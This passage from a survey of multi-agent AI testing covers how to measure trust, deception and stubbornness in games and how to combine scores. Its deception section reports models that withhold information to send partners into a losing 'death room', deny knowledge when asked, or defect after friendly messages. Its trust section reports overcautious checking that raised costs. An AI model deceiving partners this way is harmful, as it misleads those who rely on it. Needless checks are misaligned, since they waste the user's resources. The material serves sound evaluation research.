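Trust also affects how closely an agent checks its partner's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by counting the paid checks an agent makes on its partners. Because some models check more than others whatever the partner does, the study compares each agent with a copy of the same model that has no memory of earlier games. If the agent checks a reliable partner much less than the copy does, it has formed trust. Other versions of the test make one partner fail on a fixed schedule to see whether the agent directs more of its checks at that partner.

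However, checking a partner less often is not always better. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on, checking or helping imperfect partners. Every scenario gives the odds and costs, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 81.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

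Another test used 36 pairs of situations that differed only in the partner's history or in the process behind it. The best choice changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice exactly when it should have, but both of its choices were correct in only 86.1% of pairs. In one pair, the best plan was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure. A test that checked only whether behaviour changed would have missed this excess caution.

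In 32 scenarios, checking a partner before starting work was not worth its cost, but Sonnet checked in 29 of them. Some of these checks couldn't have improved any later decision. Generosity can't explain this result, because the score counts only task costs. However, the experiment didn't include a comparison with a machine as reliable as the partner, so Sonnet may be overcautious in general rather than distrustful of partners.

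Sonnet also missed chances to rely on partners in order to learn about them. In a route-planning task, booking the routes of two advisers was slightly cheaper at first than relying on one (an expected cost of 1.837 against 1.860), but it did not reveal which adviser had been right. Sonnet booked both, although this cost 9.282 over all three rounds, against 8.681 for relying on one. Across 15 such scenarios, Sonnet made the better long-term choice once, while GPT-5.6 Sol made it every time. Seven of the 15 had a counterpart in which the model could buy the information as a separate audit, and Sonnet bought it in all seven.

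## Testing deception

An agent deceives a partner when it causes the partner to believe something false and benefits from the mistake. It can do this without saying anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), someone packs a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. A lie counts as deception only if someone believes it, so a tester has to examine the partner as well as the agent.

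### Whether deception requires intent

Under the traditional philosophical definition, the deceiver must also cause the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing it to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would say that Steffi inadvertently deceived Paul, but many would say that she only misled him.

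The dispute is harder to settle for AI agents because people disagree about whether such systems have intentions at all. *AI Deception* (2025) avoids the question by defining deception through its effects: a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. The earlier survey *AI Deception* (2023) does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs either. This kind of definition is convenient for testers, who can observe effects. But it also covers an agent that learned a misleading habit in training and would keep it even if the habit no longer benefited the agent.

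*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) formally defines deception in a way that keeps intention but describes it in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, and so would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

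Their first example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T, which wants to attack only a weak opponent, sees this and decides whether to attack. S earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. T's best policy is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S then has these payoffs:

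| Action of a weak S | T attacks if S retreats | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak S therefore defends, and T leaves it alone, although T would have attacked if it had known S was weak. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better to retreat. So S defends to prevent the attack, which meets the condition of intent.

This test is hard to apply to a trained agent, because an agent that has stopped learning cannot change its policy when the tester fixes its partner's response. The tester would have to retrain it with partners that cannot be fooled or, for a language model, state in the prompt that the partner's choice is already fixed. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible state of their two games, but they expect this to become intractable in larger ones. Most testers therefore look for misleading effects first and treat intent as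 a further question.

### Feints in Running with Scissors

In Running with Scissors, two players collect rock, paper and scissors items and then play them against each other. The winner gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and a tie earns nothing. Each player can see what the other collects nearby, so an agent that plans to play scissors can openly collect rock first to try to get its opponent to collect paper.

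Not every false belief helps the agent. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception by what an observer infers about an agent's goal. In diversionary deception, any wrong inference about the goal counts. In targeted deception, the observer infers a particular false goal, and in equivocal deception, it considers the true goal and a particular false one equally likely. The table gives an example of each for an agent that is going to play scissors.

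| What the opponent expects | Its best reply | The agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | +10 |
| Paper | Scissors | 0 |
| Rock or scissors, equally likely | Rock | −10 |
| Scissors | Rock | −10 |

Only targeted deception wins here, and the opponent must be fairly confident in its false belief. The opponent will choose paper only if it thinks rock is more than twice as likely as scissors. The feint also lowers the agent's payoff, because the rock items stay in its collection and count towards its choice. If the agent collects two rock items and then six scissors, and its opponent plays only paper, the agent earns 10 × (6/8 − 2/8) = 5 points, instead of the 10 it would earn with only scissors (ignoring any items it started with).

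Reward is weak evidence of deception because an agent can win without a feint. Agapiou and colleagues describe 21 scenarios across three versions of this game, and only two use "gullible" bots, which try to counter what they see the agent collecting. Many of the others use bots that always make the same choice, so the agent only has to watch and counter it. Another bot always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice. An agent can beat it by cycling through rock, scissors and paper, which takes prediction but no false signal. The gullible bots are also weak players, so an agent may beat them just because they counter badly.

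A better measure compares bots that can see what the agent collects with bots that can't:

visibility effect = (reward with bots that can see) − (reward with bots that cannot)

Suppose a bot that cannot see what the agent collects chooses at random, so that every agent earns 0 against it on average. The feinting agent above earns 5 against a bot that can see, so its visibility effect is +5. An agent that openly collects only scissors loses 10 to the bot that can see, so its effect is −10. In a contest, being watched normally helps the opponent, so a positive effect is good evidence that the agent's visible actions misled the opponent. The tester should hide only the agent's collecting and the gaps it leaves on the map, because a bot that saw nothing would also play worse.

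### The impostor in Hidden Agenda

In Hidden Agenda, four crew members carry fuel to a central deposit while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Every 200 steps, or as soon as a crew member witnesses a freezing, all active players move to a room and spend 25 steps voting. They can see one another's votes and change their own. A player who receives at least half of the final votes is out of the game. The crew wins by depositing enough fuel or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crew member is left.

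An impostor can deceive the crew by carrying fuel like a crew member or by voting for an innocent player. But it has little need to in Melting Pot's one impostor scenario, because it can win by chasing the crew bots. In the other two scenarios, the tested agents are in the crew and their opponent is a bot that hunts openly, so these scenarios barely test whether an agent can detect deception.

Training results also show that we can infer little from a win alone. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained an impostor and four crew members together in ten separate runs. The impostor ended up winning mainly by freezing the crew in five runs, while the crew won by voting in three and by delivering fuel in two. The losing side lost too quickly to learn a counter-strategy. With a simpler type of agent, freezing dominated in all ten runs.

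It is more informative to measure what the crew believes. During training, Kopparapu and colleagues had each agent's network predict every player's role. A tester could keep this output in the crew bots and read it before and after something the impostor does:

belief shift = (probability that the agent is the impostor, after the act) − (the same probability, before it)

For example, a crew bot might start by giving each of the four other players a 25% chance of being the impostor, then lower its estimate for the agent to 10% after watching the agent deliver fuel. This is a shift of −15 percentage points, in the wrong direction. A delivery the bot did not see should leave the probability unchanged. There is some evidence that these predictions matter in play, since they improved early in training in the runs that the crew went on to win.

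Votes are a cruder record of belief, but the tester can read them without access to the network. In one episode, the impostor stayed close to a crew member and tried to freeze it but missed. The others could not tell which of the two had fired, and they voted out the innocent one. The crew's false belief benefited the impostor, but the tester cannot tell from a single episode whether the impostor stayed close to cause confusion or to get a better shot. The tester could replay the voting phase many times, sometimes making the impostor abstain, and see how often its votes change the result.

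### Comparing what an agent says, thinks and does

A language-model agent can also deceive with words, and a tester can check its claims against the record of the game. The environment in *QUACK* (2026), for instance, lets a tester reconstruct where every player went. These agents may deceive mainly through words. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites an earlier finding from the text game Hoodwinked that stronger models deceive better mainly because they argue more persuasively, and less because they act differently.

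*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores three records of each episode separately: the agent's actions, the reasons it writes before acting, and its messages to other players. Eleven models and 50 people played the benchmark's 24 games. Fixed rules score the actions. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the written reasons for qualities such as selfish motives and beliefs about others. An LLM judge sorts each message into one of 15 categories, including promises, withheld information and misdirection.

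In Werewolf, one of the games, some players are werewolves who pretend to be villagers while the group discusses whom to vote out. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100. The last column is the standard deviation of the three scores. Xie, Shi and colleagues use this standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how consistent an agent is.

| Player | Actions | Written reasons | Messages | Spread |
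|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 83 | 92 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83 | 87 | 93 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 84 | 90 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 76 | 91 | 70 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 70 | 92 | 62 | 12.7 |

People scored higher for their actions than any model did. The models built for long reasoning, such as the last two in the table, wrote excellent analyses but communicated poorly.

Each of these figures combines several indicators of how well the agent played, so none of them is a rate of deception. The spread doesn't show whether an agent is lying either, because a werewolf that plans, tells and acts on a lie well will have a spread close to zero, and an honest villager that reasons well but explains itself badly will have a large one.

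In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. The judge scored the self-interest in Kimi's written reasons at 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi's messages stayed friendly but became less committed. A tester who saw only the first nine rounds would have classed it as highly cooperative. It is debatable whether Kimi deceived its partner, because it avoided a clear promise about the final round and both players knew when the game would end.

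In another example from the benchmark, an agent wrote in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end", and then defected in round 10. The agent broke its promise, but whether it lied depends on when it decided to defect. If its written reasons in round 9 already included the plan to defect, it said something it did not believe. If the plan first appeared in round 10, it may have changed its mind. The tester therefore has to compare each message with the reasons written at the same moment, because an average over the whole episode would hide the difference.

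### Deception that nobody assigned

Unlike Werewolf, the game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) does not tell any player to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone knows this. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two agents sharing a food room earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point.

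If all four agents avoid the death room and spread out as evenly as possible, two of them have to share a food room, and the average payoff is 1.5. If one of the uninformed agents enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves and earn 2. On average, the informed agent therefore gains 0.5 points from a partner's mistake, and that partner loses 2.5.

Casey and colleagues tested eight models in 392 games, and each model played the informed agent in 49 of them. They classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok usually stayed silent or supported a plan that sent someone there.

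These rates use a broad definition of deception that includes withholding information others need. Only one of the 392 games was classified as involving a false statement about a room or about what the agent knew. Simple coordination could also explain some of the behaviour, since any plan with one agent per room puts somebody in the death room. But an agent that ignored its private information would sometimes have gone there itself. The informed agents ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, so most of them used what they knew.

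That 91% rate varied little between honest and deceptive games, so a tester could not have identified the deceivers from their rewards. The partners' results were not much more helpful. At least one partner entered the death room in 81% of games where the informed agent openly named it, and in 95% of the others. Many partners did not believe honest warnings, and those who voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest.

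When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. It fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Direct questions apparently made most models honest and led some of the others to lie instead of staying silent. Counting only false statements would have made it look as if deception had increased.

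### Whether lying in a game matters elsewhere

One objection to all these tests is that a model that lies in a game may only be playing its part. This is largely right for Werewolf and Hidden Agenda, because deception is part of the rules. A high score therefore shows how well an agent can deceive but gives little evidence of how inclined it is to do so. Skill still matters, since an agent that cannot deceive in a game is unlikely to manage it elsewhere.

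The objection is weaker for Four Bridges, but it still has some force because the prompt told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model might reasonably have taken this as an instruction to keep quiet. Casey and colleagues reply that a rational act can still be deceptive, but they accept that a model may weigh the consequences less when it sees the situation as a game. It may also behave differently because it suspects a test. When they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%.

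A further experiment gives some evidence that deception in Four Bridges is linked to honesty in other settings. Casey and colleagues applied two methods for making models more honest, both developed on quite different tasks, to Qwen3.6-27B. One adds an "honesty" direction to the model's internal activity as it runs, and the other is a form of training. The unmodified model deceived in 86% of games. The first method reduced this to 0% at its strongest setting, and the second reduced it to 6%. Whatever these methods change is therefore not specific to one kind of task. The experiment doesn't show that the models that deceive most in Four Bridges would also deceive most at work. To test that, researchers would have to run the same models in both settings and compare the rankings.

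Honesty also reduced the share of games in which the informed agent got a food room to itself, from 80% to 27% at the strongest setting. The partners in this experiment were copies of Gemma 4 31B, which believed warnings more readily and could act on them before the slower informed agent had secured a room.

### Whether written reasons are the real ones

A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its action. Xie, Shi and colleagues accept this and say they measure the quality and consistency of stated reasoning, not the hidden computation. Casey and colleagues did not score the field for their agents' private thoughts, partly because the recording is not hidden from the model.

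Leaving out an agent's private reasons avoids one error but discards evidence that can support a finding of deception. If an agent writes privately that room C is deadly and then tells a partner that room C is safe, the tester knows that it had access to the truth when it made the false statement. This holds even if the written plan did not cause the message. However, an agent that writes nothing suspicious may still be deceiving its partner.

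To learn why an agent deceived, the tester can change its incentive. In Four Bridges, for example, the tester could give the informed agent 2 points whatever happens. If the agent then warned the others, it had probably kept silent earlier to get a room to itself. If it still sent a partner to the death room, there would have to be another explanation, such as a habit of keeping secrets or a failure to think about the partner.

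## Testing stubbornness

A stubborn agent insists on its preferred outcome when its partner wants a different one. Tests of stubbornness also cover cases where the partner insists and the agent must decide whether to yield. A tester should measure the two separately, because an agent that always yields copes well with a stubborn partner but also yields to partners who would have accepted its choice.

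### Bach or Stravinsky

Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In Melting Pot's version of this game, which older literature calls the Battle of the Sexes, a player earns 3 if both choose its favourite, 2 if both choose its partner's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. Players choose by collecting items, as they do in Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

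The table gives an agent's approximate return from 50 meetings with four kinds of bot, if both players commit fully to one composer each time.

| Tested agent | Bot always picks its own favourite | Bot always picks the agent's favourite | Bot takes turns | Bot copies the agent's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its own favourite | 0 | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Always picks the bot's favourite | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
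| Alternates in step with the turn-taker | 50 | 75 | 125 | 0 |

The agent that never yields gets the best possible result with two of these bots and the worst possible result with the immovable one. With the turn-taker, it earns 50 fewer points than an agent that alternates. Whether stubbornness is a strength or a weakness therefore depends on the partner.

Agapiou and colleagues describe eight two-player scenarios, which use each kind of bot twice. Across all eight, an agent that always picks its own favourite averages about 94 points, one that always yields averages about 63, and one that plays the best reply to each bot averages about 131. Ranking agents by average score therefore places one that ignores its partner above one that always gives way.

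Responding to the partner is not enough either. An agent that copies its partner's last choice adapts to the immovable bot after one meeting, but it is always one step behind the turn-taker and almost never matches it. With a second turn-taking bot, which repeats each choice three times before switching, the agent matches in two meetings out of three and earns about 83 points.

Deadlock reduces rewards less in the actual game, because players start with one item of each kind. If each player has collected five items of its own favourite, the mismatch still gives both of them 0.61. A player that instead collects five of its partner's favourite gets 1.53, so yielding raises its reward by 0.92 per meeting rather than by 2.

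### Keeping a convention when visitors ignore it

The eight-player version has four fans of each composer, and a meeting counts only if it involves one fan of each. Some scenarios put a single tested agent among bots that all choose the same composer, and the agent does best by choosing that composer too. In others, the tested agents are residents who may have settled on one composer before bots with a fixed choice arrive. Agapiou and colleagues say the residents should stick with their convention.

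This is good advice when there is only one bot. Suppose the residents have settled on Bach and the bot, which takes a Stravinsky fan's place, always picks Stravinsky. A Bach fan then has three residents and one bot as possible partners. If it meets all four equally often, it averages 2.25 points per meeting by staying with Bach and 0.5 by switching to Stravinsky.

In two further scenarios, three bots take Stravinsky fans' places. (Agapiou and colleagues list seven residents alongside them, but an eight-player game has room for only five.) If the roles are still evenly split, a Bach fan's possible partners are one resident and three bots. When the bots pick Stravinsky, a Bach fan earns an average of 0.75 by staying with Bach and 1.5 by switching. If all five residents switched, each would earn more than before. The main score would then reward residents for abandoning the convention that the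 scenario is supposed to test. To measure how stable the convention is, the tester should look only at what residents choose when they meet each other.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Melting Pot calls swerving "dove" and driving straight on "hawk". Two doves earn 3 each, and two hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. The game tests stubbornness directly, since a player who meets a hawk earns more by swerving, although Melting Pot's 2021 chart of social concepts does not list Chicken under stubbornness.

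Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can do better than constant mutual restraint by taking turns at playing hawk, which earns each an average of (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points instead of 3. The returns from 50 meetings show that several of the two-player scenarios reward turn-taking.

| The bot | Always hawk | Always dove | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dove | 250 | 150 | None |
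| Always hawk | 0 | 100 | None |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 150 | Taking turns: 175 |
| Dove for 25 meetings, then hawk | 125 | 125 | Hawk, then dove one meeting after the bot switches: 173 |
| Hawk until punished, then tit-for-tat | 0 | 100 | Hawk once, then taking turns: 170 |

The last row, which counts one hawk move as punishment, shows why a little stubbornness can be sensible. An agent whose partner opens with hawk does not know whether the partner is immovable or will change if punished. Refusing to yield once loses 2 points if the partner is immovable and gains 70 if the partner will change, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will change is above about 3%. A tester should not count one refusal as a failure to cope with a stubborn partner.

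### Borders and berry colours

In Territory, stubbornness appears as a dispute over borders. A player claims a wall by painting it, and once the paint dries after 25 steps, the wall earns that player an average of 0.01 points per step. If two neighbours keep repainting the same wall before the paint dries, neither earns anything from it. The tester can measure deadlock by counting such walls.

When an aggressive bot invades, Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the agents either defend themselves or move to unclaimed walls elsewhere. In one version of the game with more tolerant bots, four tested agents do well to tolerate a single bot as a neighbour, while a lone tested agent among four bots can do well by claiming a large territory.

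In Allelopathic Harvest, players disagree over which colour of berry to plant. The game appeared in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) with 24 players and five colours. Melting Pot's current version has 348 plants in three colours and 16 players, eight who prefer red berries and eight who prefer green. A berry is worth 2 points to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else. Each unripe berry's chance of ripening in a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour, so berries ripen fastest when all the plants are the same colour.

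If every plant is unripe, an all-red map produces 348 × 348 × 0.000005 = 0.61 ripe berries per step, while a map that is half red and half green produces 0.30. Suppose the groups share the berries equally on the red map and each eats only its own colour on the divided one. The red fans then earn 0.61 points per step on the red map and 0.30 on the divided one, while the green fans earn 0.30 on either. If the green fans accept an all-red map, they lose nothing apart from any planting they do, and the red fans' income doubles.

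In one scenario, four players that prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green, and the four have to accept a green majority. In another, fourteen residents meet two bots that may plant against the local convention, and the residents should punish the bots if they do. A punished player freezes for 25 steps, and it loses 10 points if it is hit again within 50 steps.

The final mix of colours is weak evidence of who was stubborn, because players may differ in how quickly they can plant. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) used a version of the game in which half of each group could move only every second turn. If one group had more slow members, another colour could dominate the map even if that group never gave way. The tester should therefore record which colours each agent plants.

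### Measures

The simplest measure of yielding is the number of meetings before an agent first gives way to an immovable partner. The tester should report the median over episodes, recording "more than 50" instead of 50 for any episode in which the agent never gives way. A low number is not always best, because some partners would eventually give way. In Bach or Stravinsky, yielding at once earns 100 points over 50 meetings. Holding out against a partner that gives way after k meetings earns 3 × (50 − k) points, which is more than 100 if k is 16 or less.

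Another measure is the share of meetings in which the agent picks its own favourite. Affonso uses a version of it, the preferred-option rate, alongside the share of rounds in which the players match. The tester needs both, because an agent that always picks its favourite may be matching a willing partner or failing to match one that won't give way. The players' combined reward doesn't show who gave way, since every match in Bach or Stravinsky pays 5 points in total. In Melting Pot, where a choice is a matter of degree, the tester can use the average weight the agent puts on its favourite.

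To measure the reward lost to deadlock, the tester can count the meetings in which both players insist on their own favourites and multiply by 2, the reward for yielding. An agent that holds out against an immovable bot for ten meetings and then yields for the remaining 40 earns 80 points and has a deadlock loss of 20. Mismatches in which each player chooses the other's favourite should not count. Two turn-takers who both start with the other's favourite and always switch at the same time will never match, although neither is stubborn.

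### Commitment or failure to notice

An agent that never yields may be following a strategy of holding out, or it may not have detected what its partner was doing. A partner that changes course can help distinguish these explanations. For example, if an agent starts with hawk against the Chicken bot that switches from dove to hawk, and yields soon after the switch, it must have detected the change. If it keeps playing hawk, its choices don't show which explanation is correct.

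A control game can separate an agent that is defending its preference from one that can't read its partner. In Pure Coordination, the players earn the same reward whichever colour they match on, so an agent has no reason to hold out. If an agent follows a partner that never changes its choice in this game but not in Bach or Stravinsky, it can evidently read its partner and is probably defending its preference. If it follows the partner in neither game, we have no reason to think it is committed to its preference.

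For language models, the tester can also vary how the agent learns about its partner. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compares a condition that describes the opponent's reasoning in words with one that shows only a sample of its past moves. The same comparison can be used in Bach or Stravinsky. An agent that yields when told that its partner always picks Stravinsky, but not when shown only the partner's past moves, has trouble inferring the pattern from play. If the agent holds out even after being told, ignorance of the partner's behaviour can't be the reason.

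The agent may also notice its partner's moves but misread them. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that briefly considered that its partner might be playing tit-for-tat, which it was. But early in its reasoning the model became preoccupied with the idea that the partner was punishing or exploiting it, and it defected. Judged only by its moves, such a model could look stubborn when it is mistaken.

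### GPT-4 and the turn-taker

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play a ten-round Battle of the Sexes. A player earned 10 points when both chose its favourite option and 7 when both chose the other. The partners included other models, players that always chose the same option, and one that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. The table gives GPT-4's results as the first player, with and without an instruction to predict the partner's move before choosing.

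| Partner | Rounds matched | Rounds GPT-4 picked its favourite | Matched, predicting first | Picked its favourite, predicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its own favourite | 60% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Always picks GPT-4's favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes turns | 50% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

GPT-4 eventually gave way to the immovable partner but never to the turn-taker. It earned 50 points with the turn-taker, when alternating would have earned it 85. The results were the same when Akata and colleagues changed the option labels and the units of reward. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched to that option and stuck with it, so it was not choosing by label alone.

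GPT-4 correctly predicted the turn-taker's next move from round 5 onwards when playing and from round 3 when observing the same game, so a failure to detect the pattern doesn't explain the result well. A fixed preference for its favourite option doesn't explain it well either, because GPT-4 started alternating when it was asked for a prediction before choosing. Most likely, it could predict its partner's moves but did not use those predictions when choosing.

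GPT-4's results were less consistent when it was the second player. It never matched the partner that always picked the same option. Three other models also picked the same option in every round, yet GPT-4 matched them in zero, one and six rounds out of ten. Predicting first lowered its match rate with the turn-taker from 50% to 30%. A separate experiment with 195 people gives better evidence that the instruction helps, because those who played with the version that predicted first matched it more often and earned more.

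Swapping seats also exposes false stubbornness. Llama 2 picked the same option in every round from both seats, even though it was Llama 2's preferred option in one seat and its partner's in the other. A tester who tried only one seat would have called the model stubborn or accommodating, depending on the seat.

Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that changes its behavior, defecting once and then always cooperating. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. But when they told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. This kind of test can show whether an agent notices a change in its partner's behavior only if the agent would earn more points by responding to the change.

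### Newer models

Later models vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Both players in these games were language models, so a high match rate doesn't show how either would treat a partner that never gives way. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes, although the results varied widely between models and languages.

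Affonso gave 25 more recent models the same 10-and-7 game, with partners that always picked the same option or alternated. The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but these rates pool six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching. We therefore can't use them to judge whether newer models have learned to take turns. In Chicken, 20 of the 25 models had risk-taking scores below 0.09, which suggests that they nearly always swerved. Swerving would work well against a hawk, but a model that swerves for everyone isn't responding to its partner and misses the chance to take turns.

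Predicting a partner's next move may not be enough for two agents to take turns. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compared three ways of running Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games against copies of itself. Agents that predicted one move ahead generally failed to sustain patterns of play that depend on future rewards, while agents that inferred their partner's whole strategy and planned ahead succeeded.

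Planning matters against the copying bot in Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose an agent has just chosen the bot's favourite and correctly predicts that the bot will copy that choice at their next meeting. If the agent considers only its immediate reward, it will choose the bot's favourite again, and it will earn 2 points per meeting for the rest of the episode. An agent that plans ahead would switch to its own favourite and keep choosing it, losing 2 points once and gaining an extra point at every later meeting.

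## Combining results into scores and ability profiles

A full run of Melting Pot produces more than 250 average returns, and a return of 20 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. To compare agents across games, testers first put the returns on a common scale. They then combine the scaled returns into one total, or into a profile that estimates each ability separately. The choices made at either step can change which agent looks best.

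### Putting returns on one scale

Melting Pot uses min-max normalisation, which places each return between a bad one and a good one:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

Each scenario is scored on a scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. If the worst earns 20 and the best earns 120, an agent that earns 70 scores 0.5. A random agent, which picks its actions without looking at the screen, is meant to set the bottom of the scale, and an exploiter is meant to set the top. The exploiter trains on the test scenario itself for up to a billion steps to maximise its own reward. Because it has practised with the bots used in the test, its return should be close to the most any agent can earn.

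Exploiters often fail to set a true upper limit on scores, and Leibo and colleagues give two reasons. First, some bots are so strong that an exploiter starting from scratch has trouble learning to beat them. Agents trained by self-play learn more easily because their opponents start out equally bad and improve at the same pace. Exploiters had this trouble in Running with Scissors and in King of the Hill, a team game about holding territory. Second, the exploiters in Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open failed because they were selfish in games that require cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that shared their rewards might set a better upper limit in those games.

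For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In five of them, all in Running with Scissors, they substituted another type of exploiter, which did well. The other 11 have no reliable upper reference, so the best agent in the comparison scores 1 however badly it plays. For example, if the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 12 and the best newcomer 20, the newcomer scores 1 even if a skilled player could earn 60.

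A very bad lower reference also inflates scores, as it did in Coins. Suppose the random agent earns −200 there, the trained agents earn between 0 and 10, and an agent that cooperated successfully would earn 100. The trained agents then score between 0.95 and 1, although none of them cooperates. If the cooperating agent were the upper reference instead, they would score between 0.67 and 0.70.

These scores also depend on which other agents are in the comparison. If a later agent beats the best return, the other agents' scores all fall even though their behaviour has not changed. A tester can prevent this by fixing both reference returns in advance and publishing them with the raw returns.

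### What happens to the partners

Leibo and colleagues calculated the two secondary measures described under cooperation, the bots' average return and the equality measure Q, but not for purely competitive games, where the tested agents can gain only at the bots' expense. They also left out resident scenarios, which have too few bots for a good sample. Leaving these out is statistically understandable, but it omits the situation in which a majority can mistreat a lone stranger, and running more episodes would be a better remedy for the small sample.

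A low return for the bots can mean that the tested agents were incompetent rather than hostile. Agents trained on shared reward usually benefited the bots, but not in Chemistry or Collaborative Cooking, where many of them had failed to learn the game and helped no one. The comparison with idle players suggested for cooperation can distinguish harm from incompetence. If the bots earn less with the tested agents than with idle players, the agents are harming them.

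The equality measure has a flaw that makes it hard to compare across scenarios. Leibo and colleagues describe Q as 0 when a single bot gets all the reward, but their formula gives 1/m, where m is the number of bots. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.50 with two bots and 0.14 with seven. A simple correction makes the scale run from 0 to 1 for any number of bots greater than one:

corrected equality = (Q − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

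Equality is informative only alongside the average score, because seven bots that each earn 1 point are as equal as seven that each earn 100.

### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

In the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues wanted to reward agents that achieve their goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, but they ranked the entries only by the tested agents' per-capita return.

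The contest used four environments: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. For the next ten days, 23 teams received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and could still adjust their agents. Each team then chose up to three entries for the final test on all 51 scenarios, and its best entry counted. Most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario, but eight weaker ones played 20.

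Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline by scoring above 1 on a scale set by the Melting Pot 2.0 results. This is progress on the published results, but teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final scenarios, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended.

The winner was the hand-written entry whose Clean Up and Territory rules appeared earlier. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes its rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which favoured defection, a surprising choice for a contest about cooperation. The agents headed for red items, which stand for defection, whenever they saw any, and took green ones only if no red ones were in view. Once they had two items of one colour, they challenged the nearest available player. The rules don't depend on what the other player has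 done.

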